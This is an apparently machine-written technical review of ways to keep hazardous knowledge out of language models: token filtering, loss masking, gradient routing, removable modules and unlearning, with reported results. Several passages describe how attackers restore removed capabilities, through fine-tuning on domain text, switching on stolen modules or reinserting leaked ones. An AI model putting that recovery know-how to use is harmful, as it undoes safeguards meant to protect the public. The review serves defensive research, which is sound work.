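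Rathi and Radford measured how medical text is spread through FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Only about 23% of the pages contained no medical tokens, about 40% were a tenth medical or less, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. A classifier that sorted whole pages flagged 18% of them, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Deleting the flagged pages would therefore discard as much non-medical text as medical text, and still leave some medical text on the other pages. A rarer subject would appear on fewer pages.

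### Two ways to drop a token

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models of this size are too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping biology. Their forget domain included symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology. It excluded psychiatry, public health, and non-medical genetics and biochemistry. They measured each model's loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers from unrelated fields.

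Suppose a training page contains the sentence "Her doctor treated the malaria with quinine, and by spring she had finished the novel", and the classifier flags everything from "treated" to "quinine". Under loss masking, the model reads the whole sentence, but the flagged tokens don't count towards its loss:

loss = −Σ mᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and mᵢ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. Training never rewards the model for predicting "quinine". But "quinine" stays in the context when the model predicts the words about the novel, so the text remains coherent. Training can therefore still reward the model for working out what flagged words mean, if that helps it predict later words.

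This leak can be large enough to be useful. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could recognise toxic text without writing it. They continued the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model on data that included toxic Reddit posts, and masked the loss on sentences that a classifier scored as toxic or possibly toxic. Compared with a model trained on the same posts without masking, this model wrote less toxic text, and its internal activity separated toxic from harmless comments better. That is ideal for content moderation, but more worrying for a developer who wants a model to be ignorant of a subject, because the model can still learn from the masked text.

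Removal prevents this by replacing every flagged token with a placeholder, as well as masking its loss. The example becomes "Her doctor", a run of placeholders, and then the part about the novel. The word "quinine" no longer appears there, but the model has to learn the harmless text from sentences with missing words.

Neither method stops a model from inferring part of a missing subject from everything else. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games without checks. When these models were first shown a check, the legal reply they rated highest matched the move actually played in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for models trained on all the moves. The models trained without checks were clearly worse at telling legal replies from illegal ones. Chess is probably close to the worst case for a filter,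 because it is a closed system whose rules show up in every position.

### Labelling tokens cheaply

People can label a page as medical fairly quickly, but labelling millions of tokens by hand is impractical. Rathi and Radford instead used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something a person could name, such as references to health.

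They took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and labelled the tokens as follows:

1. One version of Claude wrote a description of each of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features, and another judged whether the description was medical. After dropping poor descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600 medical features.
2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were far more active than usual (four standard deviations above the mean). Requiring two helped to exclude tokens that set off only a broad "health" feature, such as some in biochemistry.
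3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token with some activity on a medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. This step catches all of "insert the catheter" instead of only "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole training corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of 128,000 documents and used 8.2 million of the tokens to train a classifier that needs less compute. The word "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security, so the classifier needs the words on both sides. They trained two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and fitted a linear classifier to their combined internal activity. The final version scored an F1 of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, the model behind EleutherAI's document classifier. A pair of 61-million-parameter models, with less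 than a third of ModernBERT-Large's parameters between them, scored 0.880.

Classifiers with better test scores also made better filters in these experiments, unlike in Anthropic's experiments with whole documents. Rathi and Radford checked this by having each classifier flag exactly 20% of the tokens and training models on the rest.

Their classifier identifies tokens about medicine, but a developer wants to remove the tokens that make a model good at medicine. A passage on statistics might help with a medical exam without mentioning any disease. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for tracing abilities back to training data, tests a more direct approach. The researchers fine-tuned EleutherAI's strong-filter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the proxy biology papers, and estimated how much each token had contributed to its performance on the proxy questions. Filtering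 tokens by these estimates raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for filtering random tokens. Random filtering is a weak baseline, and a comparison with an ordinary topic classifier would show whether the extra work is worthwhile.

### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford's headline result is a compute slowdown: how many times less computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's performance in the forget domain. If C_filtered is the computation spent on the filtered model, and C_match is what an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss, then

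slowdown = C_filtered ÷ C_match

The researchers trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted their medical loss against computation. C_match is the amount of computation at which that line reaches the filtered model's loss. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters and the usual 20 or so tokens per parameter, needs about 4 × 10²⁰. After token removal, it does about as well on medical papers as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of that compute, or 5.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is enough for about 22 million parameters at the same number of tokens per parameter. After document filtering, it does about as well as an unfiltered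 model trained with 1/30 of the compute, or 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is enough for about 330 million parameters.

The 7,000 figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million parameters, so finding a match at 22 million seems to require extending the line beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. Loss also falls very slowly as computation grows, so modest differences in loss correspond to huge ratios of computation. If loss fell in proportion to computation to the power −0.05, for example, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a medical loss about 56% higher, and a slowdown of 30 would mean one about 19% higher. Token removal still works much better, but the difference in what the model knows is far smaller than the roughly 200-fold difference between the slowdowns.

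The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, because extra computation lowered the filtered models' medical loss more slowly. If the unfiltered loss falls with computation C as C^(−α) and the filtered loss as C^(−β), with β smaller than α, then setting the two losses equal gives a slowdown proportional to C^(1 − β/α). If β were half of α, a hundred times more computation would make the slowdown ten times larger. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn from the few examples the filter misses.

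A large slowdown is of little use if the filter also ruins biology, so Rathi and Radford compared the two methods on 521-million-parameter models, filtering out between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same damage to medicine, token filtering consistently damaged biology less than document filtering did. When they began filtering 40% of the way through training, the slowdown was about ten times smaller than when they filtered from the start. A developer who plans to filter only the final phase of training should expect a much smaller effect.

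### Answering medical questions

Measuring loss makes loss masking look more effective than it is, because masking acts directly on loss. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, one Indian and one American. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and didn't change scores in other subjects. The smaller models couldn't be tested this way because even the unfiltered ones scored too low for a useful comparison, so the evidence that filtering works better on larger models comes only from loss.

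The models also wrote answers to health questions that people commonly search for, and Claude judged them. After token filtering, correct answers were ten times rarer according to one of the paper's figures and up to twenty times rarer according to another. Relevant and coherent answers were three or four times rarer. Document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the cause. The document-filtered model also suggested food poisoning, but named the wrong microbes. The loss-masking model gave bullying and social media as the cause, and the token-removal model gave a rambling answer about cell division. On ordinary instructions with no medical content, all the models did about equally well.

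### The cost of putting medicine back

To imitate an attacker who has the weights, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its medical loss matched the unfiltered model's. For comparison, they included an unfiltered model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity towards a random pattern when it processes text from the domain to be forgotten.

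At the largest model size, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model to recover, the loss-masking model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had by far the highest medical loss, about three times that of the token-removal model, but it fell sharply within a few steps. A very bad score before fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

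Thirteen times as much fine-tuning can still be a small amount. As Marosi and Antal point out, the fine-tuning took less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining, or at most about 70 million for the largest model. Filtering left a wider gap in larger models, but closing it took a smaller percentage of the pretraining tokens.

Marosi and Antal offer an explanation for both trends. They masked the loss on chosen skills in models of chess, molecular formulas and web text, among others, and then restored the missing training signal. In chess, the skill was getting out of check. They found that withholding examples multiplied a model's odds of choosing a legal escape over a move that leaves the king in danger by about

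(f + τ) ÷ (1 + τ)

where f is the fraction of the skill's own examples that still count towards the loss, and τ is how much the rest of the training data teaches about the skill, in the same units. As the models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015. With no examples at all (f = 0), the odds fell from about an eighth of a normally trained model's to about a seventieth. Other games teach the outline of the skill, but they help less and less with the finer points.

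Yet a model that has learned everything else well has less left to learn. Marosi and Antal compared each model with a normally trained one at the same stage. In chess and web text, once the normally trained model had passed the target level, each time its odds of answering correctly rose another 2.7-fold, the other model needed only a tenth as much data to catch up.

Recovery was also rapid at a more realistic scale. A 7-billion-parameter model trained after 97% of the text about Rust, a programming language, had been removed predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model. Once the text was restored, the filtered model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

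Their chess results also support Rathi and Radford's comparison with unlearning. Models that had never trained on escapes from check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn them as models that had learned the skill and then lost it. In this case, keeping a model from learning the skill worked much better than removing it later, but someone with good data can undo either.

### When the labels are wrong

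Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their best classifier's labels to test how errors affect filtering. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but once the rate was high, further errors did little extra harm. Before any flips, the classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Real classifiers seldom make random errors and are more likely to miss a whole topic, or everything written in slang, which could be better or worse for the developer depending on what they miss.

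A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold and filter far more text. This catches nearly all of the forget domain and a good part of the retain domain, but a large enough model can still learn the retain domain from the text that is left. The approach worked in models of up to 521 million parameters, though it made them worse at everything to some degree.

A token classifier can learn from crude labels. When Claude labelled whole sentences or documents, and every token inherited the label, the resulting filters were only slightly worse than those built with the autoencoder. In another test, strong classifiers learned from labels made by much weaker ones. Compared with the weaker classifier that labelled its data, the strong token classifier did better and the strong document classifier did worse.

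Rathi and Radford had help with labelling from Claude, which was far more capable than any model they trained. A lab building the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to help it. Gradient routing is meant to tolerate bad labels better than filtering does.

### Does a model have to know a subject to refuse it?

A chatbot should decline a question about botulism rather than answer that social media causes it. Filtering might make this harder, because a model that has never seen a subject may not recognise it. Studies of toxic text support that concern. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text with different amounts of toxic material removed. Models trained on more heavily filtered text generated less toxic text but were worse at identifying toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task.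 The models best at identifying it were trained on data from which the least toxic pages had been removed.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, to the training data of 1-billion-parameter models. They then tried to make the models' writing less toxic. The table gives its toxicity on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

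| Treatment after pretraining | Clean training data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering of the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Training on an AI model's preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan data was initially more toxic than the model trained without it, but less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues think it had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training could suppress. The benefit from steering shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

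Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary ones notably more often. The loss-masking model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

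Rathi and Radford attribute this to a difference between the two tasks. Toxic text is mostly made of ordinary words, so recognising it means understanding how people use them. Medical text is full of words that the token-removal model never saw in training, so it only has to learn to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. This would also explain the other two models' results, though Rathi and Radford didn't test that directly. The loss-masking model had received the medical words as input without learning to predict them, and the document-filtered model had trained on the medical fragments left in other pages, so medical words were less clearly unfamiliar to both models.

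In a further experiment consistent with this account, Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 61-million-parameter models. The classifiers for token-filtered models separated medical from non-medical text about as well as those for the unfiltered model, but were substantially worse at separating neurology from infectious disease.

That is enough for a developer who wants a model to refuse a whole subject, but not for one who wants it to answer most virology questions and refuse a few. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) addresses this case by keeping the dual-use knowledge in the model. During continued pretraining, the method adds a marker to hazardous sentences, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to give hazardous answers only when the marker is present. The method cut accuracy on hazardous questions by more than 75% and preserved about 90% of the model's competence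 in neighbouring subjects. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively. Because the knowledge is still in the weights, the method doesn't protect against someone who has a copy of them.

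## Training a capability into parts that can be deleted

Filters have two weaknesses that a better classifier can reduce but not remove. Training on any text the filter misses changes weights throughout the network, and the developer has no good way to find out afterwards which ones changed. Filtering also limits the model for every user, so a vetted vaccine researcher gets the same poor answers as an anonymous stranger unless the developer pays for a second model trained on the unfiltered data.

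*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid both problems. The developer trains the model on all the text but steers what it learns from the dangerous text into a separate part of the network. The developer can then delete that part from the public model and keep it in a version for specialists.

### Choosing which weights learn from which text

After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which is a list with one number for every weight. The number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The program then moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

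new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight whose gradient is −2 goes up by 0.02. Gradient routing adds one more factor, a mask that depends on the text:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

A weight with a mask of 1 trains as usual, and a weight with a mask of 0 stays frozen for that piece of text. For a page on virology, the developer might set the mask to 1 for a few hundred units reserved for virology and to 0 everywhere else. The whole network still processes the page and predicts its words, but training changes only the reserved units. By contrast, the loss masking in the previous section doesn't train any weight to predict a flagged word.

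Cloud and colleagues apply the mask slightly earlier in the calculation. A training program computes gradients backwards, starting from the loss, and each unit v receives a signal from the units u that its output feeds:

signal(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) × signal(u) × ∂u/∂v

Here ∂u/∂v is how strongly u responds to a change in v, and α is the mask on that connection. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, no gradient reaches the weights behind that connection through it.

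In one test, the researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model on educational web pages. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the training signal through at only one entry in the model's internal activations, across most of its layers. After training, the words most closely tied to that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had applied the restriction only to "California". Adding a number to that entry steered the model towards writing about California.

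### Why unlabelled text settles in the same place

Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption". They suggest that routing some of the text on a subject builds features in the reserved part that are useful for the whole subject. Those features would then help predict related unlabeled text, so the rest of the network would have little error left to learn from.

The last step is plausible because, when the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct word, the push towards that word is proportional to 1 − p. As an invented example, suppose the network without its reserved part would give the correct next word on an unlabelled virology page a probability of 10%. The push on the ordinary weights would then be proportional to 0.9. If the reserved part has already raised the probability to 90%, the push is proportional to 0.1, or one ninth as much. Absorption therefore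 reduces what the ordinary weights learn from the page but does not eliminate it.

This also explains why it isn't enough to give each subject its own module and run one module at a time. Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix, which has this design, on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. In DEMix, an unlabelled forest story passes only through the general module. The forest module can't help with the prediction, so the general module learns about forests. Deleting the forest module helped only when every forest story had a label.

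To test gradient routing, the researchers added spare units to the network, routed the gradients from selected words in the labelled forest stories to those units, and deleted the units after training. If any labels were missing, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, and it kept this advantage after fine-tuning on 64 forest stories. With perfect labels, filtering resisted fine-tuning best. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much text the researchers routed.

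That damage was severe in a larger test. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 units in each of eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on papers from the WMDP biology collection and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary educational pages. A short round of fine-tuning on ordinary pages repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two biology papers, the loss was still higher than before the deletion, by 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on ordinary pages. Excluding the 20 routed words and fragments from the measurement barely changed the biology figure, so the deletion had removed more than the ability to predict them. But the lasting effect was small, and training on two papers is a very weak attempt to restore the capability.

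### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that does less damage, called Selective Gradient Masking. A language model is a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a larger set of hidden units, which process each position in the text separately. The researchers reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units in every block for the forget domain. They then sorted the training text into three groups:

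| Text | What runs | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as forget domain | Whole network | Learn | Frozen |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network | Learn | Learn |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | Everything except the reserved weights | Frozen | Learn |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The training in the bottom row prepares the network to work without them. This step needs only a modest amount of text, which was 10% of the harmless articles in the larger of the two main tests. Most of the corpus can stay in the middle row, where absorption is supposed to handle whatever the classifier missed.

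The method masks the weight updates but lets the backward signal pass through. Cloud and colleagues blocked the signal, which also distorts what the earlier layers learn and lets data from the forget domain update some ordinary weights.

### Spanish stories and Wikipedia's biology

The smaller of the two tests trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of keeping Spanish out. Because the researchers knew the language of every story, they could hide a chosen share of the Spanish labels. Models trained on filtered data learned Spanish quickly when even a few Spanish stories slipped through. Selective Gradient Masking degraded much more slowly as more labels were hidden. With 1% of the labels missing, it removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, but the resulting model's English was only about as good as that of a model trained on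 data with 99% of the Spanish filtered out and stopped 80% of the way through training.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much got through as leakage:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and learned as much from them as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. The leakage was therefore about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns from every missed token in the usual way. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, as the absorption account predicts. Spanish is an easy target, though, because its vocabulary is so unlike that of English, whereas virology and immunology share most of their vocabulary.

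The Wikipedia test was harder. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Their labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and each article got only one topic, so articles labeled as medicine or environment still contained plenty of biology. They compared the method with a weak filter that deleted biology articles and a strict one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

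They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 95% corresponds to a 20-fold compute slowdown, and a penalty of 99% to a 100-fold slowdown.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
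| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, because they were trained with the same amount of computation on more text about other subjects. Shilov and colleagues put the penalty for masking on those subjects at 5% in some places and 6% in others. On a $100 million training run, that is like wasting $5–6 million, and the gap between the masked model and the filtered models is even larger.

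Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking offers a better trade-off than either filter, because the masked model was always worse at biology when they compared models at equal loss on the retain domain. But the masked model needed more computation to reach that loss. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who cares a great deal about medicine might reasonably prefer the weak filter, which removed slightly less knowledge of biology and kept far more knowledge of related fields.

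The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it matched the unfiltered model's loss on biology:

- The model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million biology tokens.
- The weak-filter model needed 85 million.
- The strict-filter model and the masked model each needed 92 million.

Relearning took roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the whole training set contained, which was about 137 million tokens. The masked model's slightly weaker general knowledge might have slowed its relearning. When the researchers allowed for this by starting the filtered models from earlier checkpoints, the masked model recovered about as fast as the weak-filter model. It regained some of its biology knowledge faster at the start, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial. Masking was therefore roughly as resistant to tampering as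 filtering.

The method served specialists less well. With the default settings, the model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%, because a few reserved units can't learn a whole subject efficiently when the rest of the network is frozen. Looser masking and more reserved units cut that penalty to 30%, though a biologist would still find the model noticeably worse at biology than one trained normally. Deletion then raised the penalty to 88%, compared with about 95% for filtering. Shilov and colleagues present this as an early finding.

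### GRAM: one module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a network for this purpose. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, add several small modules beside the hidden units of each block, one for each restricted subject. The output of the layer is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the large core module, and the other Eᵢ are the small ones. Each mᵢ is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off, and m₁ is always 1. The label on the training text sets the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards.

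Two probabilities govern the updates:

- **Auxiliary spread** applies to text on a restricted subject. The core and the matching module both run, and the module always learns. The core learns too, but only with this probability.
- **Core robustness** applies to general text. The core always runs and learns. With this probability, one randomly chosen module runs and learns alongside it.

Roland and colleagues tested both on children's stories, treating four of 48 topics as restricted. They compared each model with a baseline, a normal model trained on all the data. A model's score was its compute ratio, the fraction of the baseline's training computation at which the baseline reached the same loss. This is the inverse of a compute slowdown, and a score of 1 means the model matched the finished baseline. Raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the score on permitted topics from 0.88 to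 1.04, because the core was learning them too. It also raised the score on topics whose modules were off from 0.69 to 0.89, so the model kept more of the capability that switching off those modules was meant to remove.

With core robustness at 0, the core alone scored 0.98 on general text, but 0.87 with a module switched on, because the modules had never run on general text. At 1, a module was always running during training, so the core came to depend on having one, and its score with all modules off fell to 0.79. The researchers recommend moderate values for both, roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

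### Four subjects in an 800-million-parameter model

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module had 49.2 million parameters. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one with none of the restricted subjects and four with a single restricted subject each.

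GRAM came close to the filtered models on every measure and took one training run, compared with five for filtering. Its general performance nearly matched the baseline's, and with the virology module on, its compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Turning a module off raised the loss mostly on specialist words such as "fission" and hardly at all on ordinary ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each missing subject. GRAM and filtering resisted this about equally well, while MaxEnt, an unlearning method, lost most of its effect. The attack was mild compared with EleutherAI's, which used about 600 times as many tokens on a larger model.

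FT-LoRA, a simpler method, did nearly as well. It trains the core on filtered data only, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject. Its advantage is that the core never trains on virology if the labels are accurate. GRAM's core trained on about half of the virology batches, because auxiliary spread was 0.5, and the method relied on the active module to learn most of the material. But FT-LoRA generally got worse when several add-ons ran at once, while GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all four modules on, even though the network had never trained in that configuration.

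The methods differed more when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels when training 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and FT-LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as harmless, and both ended with a compute ratio of 0.85 on the restricted subjects. GRAM ran and updated every module on unlabelled text and had a ratio of 0.60, though its general performance was slightly lower than filtering's (0.96 against 0.99). The researchers had to shrink GRAM's modules to an eighth of their usual relative size to get this result, so the same design may not work equally well with complete and incomplete labels.

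Here, as in the Spanish test, labels were hidden at random, but a real classifier's mistakes are seldom random. Absorption might work less well on text that resembles no labelled example. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies this harder case using monitors with systematic blind spots. It uses gradient routing to remove unwanted behaviour that models of up to 8 billion parameters pick up during reinforcement learning. Such behaviour may not be stored in a network the same way as knowledge of virology.

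### Larger models and more modules

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data along with model size. Each model kept virology and lost the other three subjects. As the filtered models grew, they fell further behind the baseline on the missing subjects, but not on general text or virology. The researchers suspect that small models improve on any subject mostly by gaining general language skills, which they can learn from any text, while large models already have those skills and depend more on text about the subject itself.

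GRAM followed filtering closely at every size except 5 billion parameters, where it did better on virology than the trend predicted. The researchers attribute this to changing how their program combined gradients from small batches without reducing how often the model saw virology text. They marked their guess at the correct value with a dotted line. The trend is less certain at 2 and 5 billion parameters because they trained only one model of each kind at those sizes. They measured only loss, so it is unknown how these models would do on an expert exam.

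Adding modules does not increase the compute needed for training in this design. When training on children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of restricted topics from four to 20 with little change in general performance, though removal became somewhat less effective as each topic's share of the text shrank.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) argue that giving every data source its own parameters is impractical with millions of sources and prevents the model from learning across them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. For each article, they switched on its own random selection of 100 units from a shared pool of 8,000, alongside 500 units that were always on. Facts found in only one article tended to be stored in that article's units. Turning off those units removed these facts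 but left facts that were repeated in other articles.

That behaviour suits a publisher's takedown request, but not dangerous knowledge, which usually appears in many documents. A developer could treat a whole subject as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. GRAM's few large modules seem better suited to a handful of broad subjects.

### Three users and one model

Suppose a company offers the 800-million-parameter model to the public, a vaccine laboratory and the security team of a nuclear power station. The company checks who the customers are and records which modules each account may use. When a request arrives, its server looks up the account and sets the switches before running the model:

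| User | Core | Virology | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics | Lisp | Parameters in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 million |
| Vaccine laboratory | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 849 million |
| Power station's security team | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 898 million |

If all three users ask the same detailed question about a virus, the model uses the virology module only to answer the laboratory. A member of the public can't prompt the model into using the module, because the prompt doesn't affect the switches. They could still paste in a virology paper, and Shilov and colleagues expect models with deleted parts to be as vulnerable to this as models trained on filtered data.

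The core and all four modules have about 997 million parameters in total. Three separate filtered models would total 2.4 billion parameters and take three pretraining runs. Four modules also allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so the company could serve a new customer who needs only Lisp without any more training. A module can also be partly switched on. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised a module's weight from 0 to 1, performance on its subject rose with the weight and general performance stayed flat.

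An impostor who passes the vetting receives the whole virology module, including parts that the real laboratory never needed. Commercial models also go through post-training, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. They add that building GRAM into a production system would take considerable effort, which may deter leading developers.

### Adding removable parts to a finished model

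Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM both have to be in place from the start of pretraining, which is no help to a company that has already trained its model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge into removable parts afterwards. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, has four main steps:

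1. It copies the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most, relative to general text, and weakens the originals.
2. It continues training so that hazardous text updates only the copies and general text only the original experts. Extra terms in the loss teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies.
3. It deletes the copies.
4. It applies a light round of RMU to what is left.

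Deleting the copies from Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, reduced its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%, and the RMU step reduced it further to 32.4%. Deletion alone therefore left most of the knowledge in the model. The score on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, and more than half of that loss was in biology and health subjects.

Jin and colleagues report that 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning raised the biology score to only 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone rebounded to 78.3%. To get the lower figure, they put the copies back, fine-tuned the full model so that the copies could absorb any hazardous learning, and then deleted them again. A developer can do that before release, but someone who downloads the public model has no copies to put back. When the researchers fine-tuned the stripped model directly, its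 score rose to 63.0%. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so a deliberate attack would presumably raise the score further.

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) had even less success locating a capability after ordinary training. They tried four methods on models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters, and none clearly beat edits at untargeted or random places. Deciding where knowledge will go before the model learns it appears to be much easier than finding it later.

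### Stolen weights and open releases

A thief who copies the complete weights of a GRAM model gets every restricted capability. The switches are settings in the program that runs the network, so the thief can set them all to 1 without any fine-tuning or virology papers. In this respect the modular model is worse than a filtered one, which has no dangerous part to steal. The company could store the modules apart from the core and load them only on the servers that handle vetted customers, so a break-in elsewhere would expose only the core.

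For the same reason, a developer who publishes the weights has to leave out the restricted modules, because publishing them switched off would give no protection. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the modules before an open release. An attacker would then have to retrain the missing capability, much as with a filtered model.

That protection lasts only as long as the developer keeps the deleted modules secret. A module that leaks later would fit the published core exactly, and nobody can withdraw the core. When Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back into their own model, its biology score rose from 32.4% to 80.8% with no further training. A developer who never intends to serve specialists can avoid the risk by destroying the modules after training.

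## Removing a capability after training

Developers sometimes discover a dangerous capability only when they test the finished model. The filter may have missed some documents, or nobody may have thought to filter the subject. Pretraining the model again on cleaner data would cost roughly as much as the first run. Unlearning instead changes the finished model's weights. The developer collects a forget set, a sample of text on the subject to be removed, and a retain set, a sample of text on other subjects. This takes far less labelled text than a filter does. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

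Early unlearning methods mostly aimed to erase particular people's records to protect privacy. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead tried to remove knowledge of whole subjects, and they released the WMDP questions partly to measure whether unlearning worked. They had in mind closed models, where a company would serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted virologists and security professionals.

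### Raising the loss on purpose

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. On its own it tends to damage the whole model, so researchers usually add ordinary training on the retain set. The combination, known as gradient difference, minimises

L = −L_forget + a × L_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the model's losses on the two sets, and a controls how strongly training protects the retain set.

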